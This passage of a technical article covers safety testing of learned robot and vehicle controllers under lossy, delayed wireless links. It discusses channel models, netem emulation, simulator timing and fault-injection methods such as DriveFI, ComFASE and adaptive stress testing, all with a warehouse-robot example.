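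$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, f$$

where $L$ is the error that training tries to reduce. If no value was ever missing in training, $f$ was always 0, and so was the adjustment. The weight still has its random starting value, and the first real gap adds a random number to the unit. Some training methods shrink unused weights towards zero, in which case the network simply ignores the flag.

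The gaps in training should also have the same causes as the real ones. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, apply the statistical theory of missing data to sequential decisions. They represent a missing value by its own symbol, and distinguish whether the probability of a gap depends on nothing in the situation, on values that the controller did receive, or on the missing values themselves. Let $b(s)$ be the probability of a situation $s$ before the gap, and $m(s)$ the probability that a message goes missing in that situation. After a missing message, Bayes' rule gives

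$$b'(s) = \frac{m(s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'} m(s')\,b(s')}$$

If $m$ is the same in all situations, it cancels out, and the gap contains no information. Wendland and colleagues prove that $m$ also cancels if it depends only on received values. A controller can then estimate the current situation without knowing how often messages go missing, but it still needs to know this to plan ahead, for example to avoid an aisle with poor reception.

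A forklift that blocks the signal is different, because its own position goes missing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forklift is in the aisle, and 50% of messages go missing when it is there, but only 2% when it isn't. After a single missing message, the probability of a forklift is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9} \approx 0.74$$

A planner trained with randomly deleted messages would learn to treat gaps as uninformative, and would continue as if the chance were still 10%. Wendland and colleagues exclude gaps that do carry information from their guarantees, since received data alone does not generally show how often they occur. In the warehouse, the solution may be fairly simple, because the camera logs what it sends. Engineers can compare that log with the robot's and train the network on the real pattern of gaps.

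### Rules for software without random errors

*VEDLIoT* (Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues, 2022) is an overview of a European project on deep learning in networked devices. It explains that standards based on IEC 61508 assume software has only systematic faults. Kaiser and colleagues consider this assumption wrong for deep learning because deep learning is probabilistic. That description is not quite accurate for a network with fixed weights, which always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic in the literal sense.

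The assumption fits poorly for another reason. The standards rely on careful development to prevent systematic failures, whose probability cannot in general be quantified, according to the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-3. Morikawa and Matsubara note that a learned component can give wrong answers even if its developers did everything right. If the warehouse network misjudges one update in 10,000, it does so about seven times an hour. Most of these errors will be harmless, but they are too frequent to ignore, and they don't belong in the hardware failure rate.

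The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508-3 lists AI for fault correction as not recommended. Morikawa and Matsubara attribute this to dynamic reconfiguration, because a system that changes during operation is no longer the one that engineers tested. Zhang and Li infer that the standard can't be used to verify neural control software at all. That seems too broad, since a planner with fixed weights does not reconfigure itself. However, a network that works out a missing obstacle position from other data does something close to fault correction, so the entry is still relevant to the warehouse robot.

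In the 2025 draft, the third edition's requirements on AI are limited to references to external guidance. The British standards body BSI published the scope of Part 1 under the same title as IEC's draft. That scope uses three classes of software technology that also appear in TR 5469. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The draft of Part 1 covers class I, but it covers class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III, so the planner may well fall outside the standard.

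The timetable is also uncertain. The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508-3 (IEC, 2026) closes on 13 November 2026, and Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. The new edition also adds requirements on regression testing, the repetition of old tests after a change. Retraining a planner could mean repeating nearly all of them.

### A conventional boundary around the network

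Conventional software also fails on unexpected input. If a programmer forgets to check the flag, a hand-written planner will act on a substitute zero just as readily as a network. The two differ mainly in how they are repaired. In the planner, a reviewer can find the missing check, a programmer can add it, and it will still be there after a new pallet type is introduced.

The same check can protect a network if conventional code in front of the planner reads the flag and stops the robot, so that the network never receives a substitute value. Stopping at every lost message would leave the robot hardly moving, so a more practical design lets the network continue through short gaps, perhaps of up to two messages, and stops the robot after a third consecutive loss. The network then needs training only for short gaps, and a tester has far fewer combinations to cover. This is probably the best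 use of training for missing data, because the robot's safety during a long outage no longer depends on that training.

Checks on the output can help too, as long as they don't repeat the network's mistakes. Kaiser and colleagues describe a service that verifies the output with its own copy of the model. This can reveal a hardware fault or an attack on the device that runs the original, but not a wrong reaction to a zero in the input, because the copy reacts the same way.

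Morikawa and Matsubara go further and place an independent safety mechanism outside the learned component. This mechanism must meet the original SIL, and the network no longer counts as safety-related. For the warehouse robot, that would mean a conventional stopping function developed to SIL 2. TR 5469 allows existing standards to apply if AI has no impact on the safety function, but it puts AI that changes how often that function has to act in a separate category. The planner probably belongs in that category, because the stopping function has to act much more often if the planner steers towards racks whenever data is missing.

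The stopping function must also be independent of the planner, and showing this requires analysing both cascading and common-cause failures. None of the 83 papers in Zhang and Li's review, all from 2011 to 2018, focused on defence against common-cause failure. In the warehouse, the most obvious common cause is the Wi-Fi link. If the stopping function gets obstacle positions from the same ceiling camera and over the same Wi-Fi as the planner, a parked forklift can cut off both the planner and the stopping function at once.

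## Models of a degraded channel

Testing the warehouse robot by parking a real forklift in front of the antenna would be slow, hard to repeat and possibly dangerous. Testers therefore mostly use a channel model, a mathematical or recorded description of how a link delays and loses messages. The choice of model matters because a robot can pass every test on one model and crash on another with the same average delay and loss.

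| Channel model | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | Data that is always equally old | Jitter and loss |
| Random delay for each message | Jitter | Slow periods, such as congestion, and often the right order of messages |
| Independent loss | The average loss rate | Bursts |
| Burst loss | Several losses in a row | The place and cause of an outage |
| Replay of a recording | Whatever happened that day, including congestion and handovers from one access point or mobile cell to the next | Whatever didn't happen, and the effect of the robot's own movements |
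| Radio-network simulation | Signal strength and competition for the channel as the machines move | Details of the building and the radios that nobody modelled |

### Constant and random delay

A constant delay is easy to simulate and easy to correct. If the obstacle positions are always 200 ms old, the robot's software can subtract the same 0.4 m each time. On a real link, the delay and the correction it requires change from message to message.

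The next simplest model draws every delay at random. Purves and Liò use a normal distribution, cut off at zero, for their Wi-Fi settings. This adds jitter but leaves out slow periods. On a congested network, a message that waits 150 ms in a queue usually has others waiting behind it, whereas in the model the next delay is probably close to the average.

Independent delays can also put messages in the wrong order. The camera sends a message every 50 ms, so a message overtakes the one before it if its delay is more than 50 ms shorter. With the settings for degraded Wi-Fi (a mean of 80 ms and jitter of 40 ms), this happens to nearly one in five pairs of consecutive messages. Real links may reorder fewer messages. In *Vehicle Teleoperation*, Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022) sent 5,000 image frames from a vehicle in a city over 4G, and the data arrived in order as long as the connection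 was stable. A robot that discards overtaken messages could therefore lose almost a fifth of its data just because the model makes delays independent.

### Burst loss

The simplest loss model drops each message with a fixed probability, regardless of whether the previous one arrived. The Gilbert-Elliott model adds memory through two states, good and bad. Between one message and the next, a good link turns bad with probability $p$, and a bad link recovers with probability $r$. In the version used here, the link delivers every message in the good state and none in the bad state.

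In the long run the link turns bad as often as it recovers, so if $L$ is the share of time in the bad state, $(1-L)\,p = L\,r$. This share is also the average loss rate. Each burst ends with probability $r$ after every lost message, which gives the mean burst length $B$:

$$L = \frac{p}{p+r}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{r}$$

Suppose the warehouse link loses 10% of its messages in bursts that average five messages. Then $r = 0.2$ and $p = 0.022$. In an hour with $N = 72{,}000$ messages, the expected number of gaps with at least $k$ losses in a row is

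$$N(1-L)\,L^k \quad \text{for independent losses}, \qquad N(1-L)\,p\,(1-r)^{k-1} \quad \text{for bursts}$$

| Losses in a row | Gaps per hour, independent losses | Gaps per hour, bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6,480 | 1,440 |
| 3 or more | 65 | 922 |
| 4 or more | 6.5 | 737 |
| 10 or more | 0.0000065 | 193 |

The bursty link has fewer gaps overall, but more than 100 times as many gaps of four or more losses. After four losses the data is up to 300 ms old, so the robot may have driven 0.6 m since the last picture. Gaps of ten or more losses, during which the robot drives at least 1.2 m, occur about once in 18 years with independent losses and every 19 seconds with bursts. A robot that stops at the third consecutive loss would stop about 65 times an hour with independent losses and 922 times with bursts. A test report that gives only "10% loss" therefore leaves out most of what determines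 the hazard.

Even the bursty model makes long outages too rare. A burst has a 20% chance of ending after every message, no matter how long it has lasted. The probability that a given burst lasts ten seconds, or 200 messages, is about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, so the model almost never produces an outage like the one caused by the parked forklift. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) describes an extension, the Fritchman model, which has several bad states and is commonly used to model signal fades in mobile links. For the forklift, a separate test that cuts the link for ten seconds is simpler.

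### Replaying a recording

A recording of a real link contains bursts, congestion and handovers, so testers don't have to model them if they keep the recorded messages in order. The trace mode of Purves and Liò's software instead draws delays at random from the recording. This preserves the proportion of slow messages but scatters them, much like the random model above.

Even a replay in the original order can put outages in the wrong place in a closed-loop test, because the robot under test may not move as the recorded one did. Suppose the recorded robot reached a dead spot behind a steel rack after 20 seconds. The robot under test brakes for a person and gets there after 30 seconds, but the replayed outage still comes after 20, when the robot is in the open aisle. Linking the recording to positions instead of times fixes this for outages caused by racks, but not for those caused by forklifts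 or by congestion from other robots.

### Fitting a model to measurements

The burst model needs only a log of which messages arrived. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) marks each missing sequence number with a 1 and each received one with a 0, and estimates $p$ and $r$ from the resulting series. If an hour's log from the warehouse shows 7,200 lost messages in 1,440 separate gaps, then

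$$r = \frac{1{,}440}{7{,}200} = 0.2, \qquad p = \frac{1{,}440}{64{,}800} \approx 0.022$$

where 64,800 is the number of messages that arrived.

These values are valid only for 20 messages a second. According to *Exploiting the Path Propagation Time Differences in Multipath Transmission with FEC* (2009), losses on the same path are much burstier when packets are 5 ms apart than when they are 100 ms apart. If the warehouse sent 40 messages a second, a signal blockage of the same length would drop nearly twice as many messages in a row. It is safer to record burst lengths in seconds and recalculate $p$ and $r$ for each message rate.

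For delays, a popular choice is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which has a lower limit and a long tail when its shape parameter $\xi$ is positive. The probability that a delay is at most $x$ is

$$F(x) = \exp\left(-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the location and $\sigma$ the scale. Prakash and colleagues fitted it to their 5,000 frames and obtained $\xi = 0.29$, $\mu = 200$ ms and $\sigma = 9$ ms, with a lower limit of about 169 ms. The fit covers more than the 4G link, because their delay includes camera exposure and the encoding and decoding of the image.

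With these parameters, half of the frames take less than about 204 ms, but one in 10,000 takes more than about 620 ms. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put that limit at about 290 ms. At 20 messages a second, one in 10,000 means one every eight minutes, so a tester who chose the normal distribution would miss delays that matter. However, the 620 ms figure is extrapolated beyond the data, because 5,000 frames contain on average only 0.5 frames that slow, and the true value could be quite different.

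Other measurements support the GEV distribution for 4G. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) fitted it to 9,000 delays from a remote-driving test. *An experimental evaluation and characterization of VoIP over an LTE-A network* (2020) compared ten distributions for jitter and round-trip time on a moving 4G connection and chose GEV. GEV is less clearly the best choice for 5G. *A QoE-Driven Framework for O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026) examined virtual-reality traffic at a 5G base station and found that no distribution fit the intervals between packets best in every scenario, although it preferred GEV for its flexibility. Headset traffic is also a poor basis for modeling a vehicle that moves between cells.

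Whatever the distribution, its parameters may not fit another network. Prakash and colleagues used a constant delay of 60 ms for driving commands sent to the vehicle, which they considered high. Ding and Eskandarian also used 60 ms as the nominal delay in their simulations, but when they drove a model car over a real 4G link, the commands took about 100 ms and the return path about 300 ms.

### Emulation with netem

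A network emulator applies a channel model to real messages, so a tester can use it with the actual robot and its actual software. The standard tool on Linux is netem, which holds back or drops packets as they leave a computer. For the warehouse, a tester could run this command on the camera's computer:

`tc qdisc add dev eth0 root netem delay 30ms 10ms distribution normal loss gemodel 2.2% 20%`

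It adds a delay of 30 ms with 10 ms of jitter, and burst losses with $p = 0.022$ and $r = 0.2$. The Linux manual page *tc-netem(8)* also lists options for damaged, duplicated and reordered packets, and a seed that makes the random losses repeatable. The page describes the settings for radio links that send in bursts, such as Wi-Fi, as only a "crude approximation".

The channel conditions a tester sets may differ from those the robot gets. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, found three such problems in the emulator used in a study for 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks.

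The study's software passed the desired loss rate to netem as $p$, although $p$ is only the probability that a burst begins. A setting meant to give 1% loss therefore gave an expected loss of 2.78%. In the warehouse, the same mistake of setting $p$ to 10%, with $r$ at 20%, would produce 33% loss.

The manual page recommends a second option, "correlation", for making independent losses burstier. Bouazizi ran netem's algorithm ten million times at 0.1% loss with 25% correlation and got no losses, compared with 10,074 without correlation. A robot tested with these settings would therefore lose no messages. The option blends each random number with the previous one, and the blended numbers rarely fall below the small threshold at which netem drops a packet.

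The third problem is that jitter reorders packets, because netem draws a separate delay for each packet and lets packets overtake each other. In measurements that Bouazizi cites, with groups of eight packets sent every 40 ms, about 65% arrived out of order on a profile meant to represent urban 5G. Reordering would affect a camera image, which takes many packets, far more than a list of obstacle positions that fits into one. Limiting the data rate inside netem reduces the reordering, but on another profile it also raised the median delay from about 110 to 167 ms. A tester should therefore measure delay, loss and order at the robot and report those values instead of the netem settings.

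### Coupled simulators

An emulator does not track the robot's position. To include the effect of position, engineers connect a simulator of the machines to a simulator of the network. *ComFASE* (Malik, Maleki and colleagues, 2022) combines the traffic simulator SUMO with the network simulator OMNeT++, and uses Veins for models of the radio between vehicles. SUMO moves the vehicles, the network simulator uses their positions to calculate which messages arrive and when, and the vehicles' controllers use those messages to set the next acceleration.

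With such a coupling, loss and delay depend on how many robots there are and how they move. If ten more robots enter the warehouse, they compete for the same channel and the delays grow. If a robot slows down behind a rack, it stays in the dead spot for longer. The user has to choose a radio protocol, message size, sending rate and a formula for how the signal weakens with distance. Malik and colleagues warn that the results are only as useful as these models are accurate and representative. Their formulas include one for a signal in free space and one for a signal that reflects off the ground, and neither would describe an aisle between steel racks very well.

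### Why a paused simulator hides delay

A channel model can't show how delay affects driving if the simulated world stops while the controller waits. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, stops this way in its synchronous mode. *Pylot* (2021) explains that the simulator pauses after it sends the sensor data, and that the command takes effect instantly, however long the controller took to compute it. If a tester used netem to add 100 ms between such a simulator and the controller, the test would take longer but the car would drive as before.

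*SWIFT* (2026) presents a neural network for driving and reports its score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. The benchmark normally waits for each decision, which conceals the effect of slow ones. Its driving score measures how much of a route the car completes, with deductions for violations. The network takes about 110 ms per decision and scored 80.30 under these rules. Another model in the comparison needs 2.5 seconds per decision but scored 79.31. On a real road, where traffic does not wait, the gap between the two would probably be much more than one point.

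Letting the simulator run freely is not a good solution either, because the result depends on the speed of the test computer. If the simulator runs at half real speed, 100 ms of computing uses only 50 ms of simulated time. *Reflex* (2026), which tests robot arms, corrects for this by scaling the measured computing time by the ratio between simulated and real speed.

*Roboclock* (2026) still pauses the world while the model computes, but then advances it by the measured computing time plus a fixed control delay, while the robot carries out its earlier commands. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does something similar in CARLA, where the car keeps its old command for as many whole 50 ms steps as fit into the computing time, so 130 ms counts as two steps, or 100 ms. This rounding is a weakness because 99 ms counts as a single step, the same as in an ordinary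 paused test. At 2 m/s, the warehouse robot would cover about 20 cm in 99 ms.

A tester also has to model what the real robot does while it waits. In *VLALagBench* (2026), a robot either holds its position until the next commands arrive or continues with the old ones. The warehouse robot keeps rolling, so a test in which it held its position would hide most of the danger.

*DrivingBench* (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving under its last command while the model computed the next one. With one model, Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 m between the last image given to the model and the moment the car accepted Astra's command.

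## Fault injection and the search for dangerous faults

A channel model produces faults about as often as a real link does, so a tester who relies on it alone may wait a long time for a dangerous one. Fault injection is quicker because the tester deliberately introduces a fault, such as four lost messages in a row just as somebody steps into the robot's path, and observes how the robot reacts.

### One campaign, step by step

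A campaign is a series of runs with different faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines each fault by its type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. The tester also has to choose a place. In the warehouse, the fault could be a complete loss of messages on the link from the camera to the robot, which begins when a person steps into the aisle and lasts 200 ms. The expected hazard is a collision. The campaign then goes as follows:

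1. The tester chooses a driving scenario and lists the faults to inject.
2. The robot drives the scenario without a fault. Engineers call this a golden run.
3. The robot drives the same scenario again. When the person appears, the injector blocks the link, and 200 ms later it restores it. The run continues to the end of the scenario, because the robot may hit something seconds after the link has recovered.
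4. The tester compares this run with the golden run and classifies the outcome.
5. The tester repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next fault on the list.

One golden run is a poor basis for comparison, because two runs of the same closed-loop test are rarely identical. If the robot passes the person at 1.0 m in the golden run and at 0.9 m in the run with the fault, the difference may be chance. Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Kayotee*, therefore use golden runs to establish the normal range of every value they monitor in Nvidia's driving software. A fault counts as activated only if it pushes a value out of that range or stops the software. They published the method but no results, for proprietary reasons. Their outcome classes also suit the warehouse:

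| Outcome | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Masked | Every value stays within its normal range |
| Crash or hang | The planner stops running |
| Silent data corruption | The planned path changes, but no error message appears |
| Actuation error | The robot steers or brakes differently |
| Safety breach | The robot can no longer stop before it reaches the person |
| Accident | The robot hits the person |

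The middle classes matter because a path that shifts by 10 cm may be harmless in this aisle but cause a collision in a narrower one.

### Four places to inject a fault

| Place | What the tester changes | Does it represent a communication fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The link | Delays, drops, repeats or damages messages | Yes, and the safety layer takes part in the test |
| The model's input | Replaces, freezes or alters the data | Only if the safety layer would let this input through |
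| Inside the model | Alters weights or intermediate values | No, it represents a fault in the computer or its software |
| The model's output | Delays, drops or alters commands | Only if commands travel over a link |

Suppose a tester changes a rack's reported position from 1 m to 5 m at the planner's input. A safety layer would almost certainly discard a message corrupted this way on the link, so the test represents a mistake by the camera's software more than a link fault. Zeros and held values at the planner's input do represent link faults, because the planner may receive them. A test that disturbs only the link may show little about the planner if the watchdog stops the robot before the planner can do anything wrong, so a thorough campaign needs to inject faults both on the link and at the planner's input.

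Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, altered the camera images of a driving network and, in other runs, the network's weights and intermediate values. Both kinds of change made the car collide or break traffic rules in some runs. These results provide little evidence about the effects of a bad link, since a lost image and a maliciously altered one are different inputs.

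Robot software often consists of separate programs that exchange messages on named channels, so faults are fairly easy to inject. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes an injector for a racing car that redirects the chosen channels to itself. The injector passes every message on unchanged until the tester activates a fault, and the other programs don't need to be modified. The same method would work for the warehouse robot, but an injector between the safety layer and the planner would bypass the safety layer.

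### AVFI: delaying a driving network

AVFI (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) was an early tool that treated timing faults as a separate class from faults in the sensor data, the hardware and the network's weights. Timing faults include delay, loss and delivery in the wrong order.

AVFI delayed the commands of a neural network that drove a simulated car in CARLA using one front camera. The delays ran up to 30 frames, and at 15 frames a second the longest meant that the car acted on decisions two seconds old. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly, which is unsurprising at the longest delay because a car at 50 km/h covers 28 m in two seconds. Delays of two or three frames (133 or 200 ms) are more relevant for most links.

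AVFI also measures the time between a fault and the first traffic violation, which shows how long a monitor has to detect the fault and react. If the warehouse robot typically hits a rack 600 ms after the link fails, a watchdog with a 500 ms timeout is probably too slow, because it leaves the robot only 100 ms to brake.

### ComFASE: 11,275 attacks on a platoon

The ComFASE experiments by Malik and colleagues are an example of a systematic fault-injection campaign on a radio link. Four simulated cars drove in a platoon, one close behind another, and accelerated and braked in a regular wave. Each car sent its data to the others ten times a second, and a conventional cruise controller used this data to keep the distance between cars. The injector delayed every message that the second car sent or received.

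The campaign combined 25 start times within one wave, 15 delays from 0.2 to 3 seconds and 30 durations from 1 to 30 seconds, for a total of 11,250 runs. The runs took about seven hours on a desktop computer.

| Outcome | Criterion | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Collision (or braking harder than 5 m/s², which never occurred without one) | 5,923 |
| Benign | Braking harder than in the golden run, up to 5 m/s² | 4,941 |
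| Negligible | Changed behaviour, but no harder braking than in the golden run | 386 |

In another 25 runs, the injector blocked the second car's messages until the end of the simulation, and every run ended in a collision. This brought the total to 5,948 collisions in 11,275 runs. In the delay runs, the third and fourth cars caused about 35% of the collisions by driving into another car, although the injector had not interfered with the link between them. A tester who watches only the car with the faulty link would miss these collisions.

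The danger of an attack depended heavily on when it began. It was greatest when the lead car was accelerating hard, because the cars behind kept using that acceleration value after the lead car had begun to brake. Extending an attack beyond four seconds made little difference, so 26 of the 30 durations, or 87% of the runs, added little information.

The cars had no protection against communication faults, so the 53% collision rate is less alarming than it would be for a real platoon. The communication model contained no safety mechanisms, and no car had its own sensor to measure the distance to the next car. A safety layer with a watchdog timeout shorter than 200 ms would have detected every delay in the campaign, but the cars would still have needed a safe way to react.

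### Why random injection wastes runs

ComFASE tried every combination on a grid. This becomes impractical with more kinds of fault and more places to inject them, so testers often pick faults at random. Most random faults are harmless because of their timing.

Suppose the warehouse robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. Just after the camera takes a picture, a person steps out 1.5 m ahead. If the next three messages go missing, the robot drives almost 0.5 m before it starts braking and stops just short of the person. If four go missing and nothing else stops the robot, it drives almost 0.6 m before it starts braking and hits the person.

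The camera sends 12,000 messages in a ten-minute run, and a four-message gap causes this collision only if it begins at one particular message. A tester who chooses the starting message at random needs 12,000 runs on average to hit it, or 83 days of simulated driving, while a tester who knows when the person steps out needs only one run.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used their tool DriveFI to inject 5,000 random faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. Of the single-bit faults, 1.93% changed the commands sent to the car, and the software recovered each time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang, which a backup system should be able to detect.

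They give three reasons why the software masks so many faults. It recalculates its commands many times a second, so a single bad value soon disappears. Its filters smooth out sudden jumps. In most scenes, no other car or pedestrian is close enough for a brief mistake to matter. Faults that lasted 10 to 100 frames did more damage. In one run, Baidu's software applied full throttle for 30 frames and had no time left to brake. This is a reason to inject bursts of losses on a link instead of single ones.

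### DriveFI: predicting which faults are critical

DriveFI finds dangerous moments by calculating a safety margin for every frame:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, another car changes lanes and reduces the margin from 20 m to 2 m. A wrong throttle command at that moment causes a crash, whereas a moment earlier the car could have recovered.

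To avoid simulating every fault, Jha and colleagues predict each fault's effect with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each variable depends on others. They train the network on golden runs and runs with random faults. For each frame of a golden run, the search replaces one value with a faulty one, predicts the car's speed and direction one step later, and uses these to calculate the new margin. They simulate only the faults predicted to be critical.

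They applied this to three city scenarios with Baidu's software. With 41 types of fault and 2,400 frames, each scenario has 98,400 possible faults, and simulating all the faults in one scenario at nine minutes each would take 615 days. In under four hours, the search predicted 561 critical faults across the three scenarios. Simulating these took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused hazards. A hazard means the car came within 1 m of an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane, so some of the 460 may have been near misses.

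The paper's claimed speed-up of 3,690 times is the ratio of 615 days to four hours. The four hours exclude 54 hours of simulation, while the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios. With the simulation and all three scenarios included, the speed-up is about 760 times, not counting the time for the training runs.

The comparison with random injection is also less clear than it looks. The three scenarios have 295,200 possible faults in total. If the 5,000 random faults had come from that list, about eight should have been hazards:

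$$5{,}000 \times \frac{460}{295{,}200} \approx 8$$

The random faults were evidently a different mix from those in the guided search. They included bit flips in the graphics processor that ran Nvidia's software, while the guided search put extreme values into Baidu's software. Even so, 5,000 runs at nine minutes each take a month, so random injection from the same list would find about eight hazards a month, compared with about eight an hour for the guided search.

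The critical faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. The warehouse equivalent is the first message that contains a new person, so a tester should start by deleting that message. DriveFI's predictions would need to be extended for a bad link, however, because they cover only one step, and a burst of ten lost messages affects at least ten steps.

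### Reinforcement learning as a fault injector

A tester can also let a program learn by trial and error which faults are dangerous. In reinforcement learning, the program receives a reward after each action and gradually prefers actions that earn more. Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection*, used it to attack a conventional adaptive cruise control in simulation. The learning program chose when the speed sensor would fail and at what value it would get stuck. Its reward was

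$$R = \left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^2 + 0.1\,v - t$$

where $x$ is the distance to the car in front in metres, $v$ the car's own speed and $t$ the time. The first term is 1 at a distance of 10 m and 100 at 1 m, so near misses earn far more than ordinary driving. This guides the program towards a collision before it has caused one. A reward only for actual collisions would give it nothing to learn from until it had found the first by luck.

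In 100 simulations, the learning program built by Moradi and colleagues found 19 critical faults, compared with 3 for random injection. It found its first after 3 simulations, while random injection took 15. The figures for random injection are averages of only two attempts, and the comparison leaves out the time the researchers spent designing and tuning the program, which they describe as considerable. The faulty values also repeated often, so the 19 critical faults may represent only a few different weaknesses.

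They warn that a badly designed reward can lead a search away from the dangerous faults, so a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. This is a practical problem for a learned controller because, after retraining, the old reward may no longer lead the search to the controller's new weaknesses.

### Adaptive stress testing

A program that earns its reward for collisions alone will happily cut the link for a whole minute. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by searching for the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. If $p(a_i)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $i$, the search tries to

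$$\text{maximize} \quad \prod_{i} p(a_i) \quad \text{such that the system fails}$$

The reward at each step is $\log p(a_i)$, so the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of this product. If a run ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure. It therefore learns first to cause a failure and then to make that failure more probable.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using one small camera image a second. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was at most about 1 m from the centre line after 20 seconds. The search then added noise to the images, using a verification tool to find the noise pattern that changed the steering most.

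When no pixel could change by more than 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. With a limit of 2.8%, it found noise that steered the aircraft more than 10 m off centre in 26 steps. With a limit of 4%, this took only 11 steps, and the method assigned the shorter sequence a higher probability. The method calculates probability only from the size of the noise, but real noise would very rarely form the worst possible pattern. The probabilities are therefore useful for ranking failures but not for estimating how often they occur.

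Replacing image noise with lost messages is easy, but the ranking then depends on the channel model. Suppose the warehouse robot fails either after two single losses at particular moments or after four losses in a row. Both links in the table lose 10% of their messages, but the second loses them in bursts that average five messages. The probabilities are approximate and assume that the link is working just before each gap.

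| Pattern | Independent losses | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate single losses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Four losses in a row | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 440 |

The search would report the two single losses as the most probable failure if losses were independent, and the four in a row if they came in bursts. The product formula assumes that disturbances are independent, so for a bursty link the tester has to replace each $p(a_i)$ with a probability that depends on the previous message.

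### Worst cases that another controller would survive

Some conditions are too bad for any controller. If the warehouse link fails for ten minutes, no planner can deliver a pallet on time, and a search for the worst result would keep returning such outages. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search instead for conditions in which a learned controller does badly and another controller does well. The measure is regret:

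$$R(e) = J(\pi^*_e; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

where $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $J$ is the performance under those conditions, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $\pi^*_e$ is the best available alternative. In practice, the alternative is the best of several conventional controllers. All of them run under the same conditions, and a reinforcement learning program varies these conditions to increase the regret.

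The controllers in this study manage network traffic and computing jobs. One of them, Sage, decides how fast a computer sends data. On a fast link with occasional losses, it slowed down so much that its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional method. In the worst conditions that the search found, Sage performed 63.8% below the best alternative on average, compared with only 1.7% on normal recordings. For Park, which distributes jobs among servers, the figures were 43.5% and 0.3%.

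Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is close to the true worst case if the search comes close to the best solution of its own problem and the conventional controllers come close to the best possible performance. Neither gap is easy to measure for a real system, but the true worst case is at least as bad as the one found.

The idea would work well in the warehouse. A tester could run the same sequences of losses on the learned planner and on a simple planner that slows down when its data gets old. If only the learned planner collides, the developers have a failure they can fix. If both collide, the problem is more likely the robot's speed, its braking distance or the link.

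### Campaigns on embedded hardware

A fast desktop computer can hide timing problems that occur on the smaller computer in the vehicle. For *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) therefore ran driving software on the kind of embedded computer a vehicle would carry and connected it to a simulator over Ethernet. They delayed the time stamps of camera images, and the software discarded images that were too late. They tested a modular system, with separate parts for perception, planning and control, and PilotNet, a simple network that turns front-camera images directly into steering commands. The table gives the percentage of successful missions.

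| Images dropped | Modular: overtaking | Modular: following | Modular: sharp turn | PilotNet: lane following | PilotNet: sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.1 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 2% | 87.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 5% | 73.8 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 10% | 54.6 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 84.6 |

The manoeuvre matters more than the type of system. Both systems drove only one manoeuvre in common, the sharp turn, and the difference between them there is small. At 2% loss, the rate that Purves and Liò use for normal Wi-Fi, one overtaking attempt in eight fails, while following another car is hardly affected. A campaign that tested only following would have missed the overtaking failures.

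Writing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to do it. Given a normal driving scenario and a description of the fault, the model writes a program for the simulator. For the modular system, about 89% of its programs compiled and ran, compared with 55% for an untrained model. The generated tests reproduced the general trend but not every value. For overtaking with 10% loss, they gave a success rate of 62.3% instead of 54.6%. A tester could use these tests to look for weak manoeuvres and then repeat the important runs with real fault injection.

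### From a simulated failure to a real one

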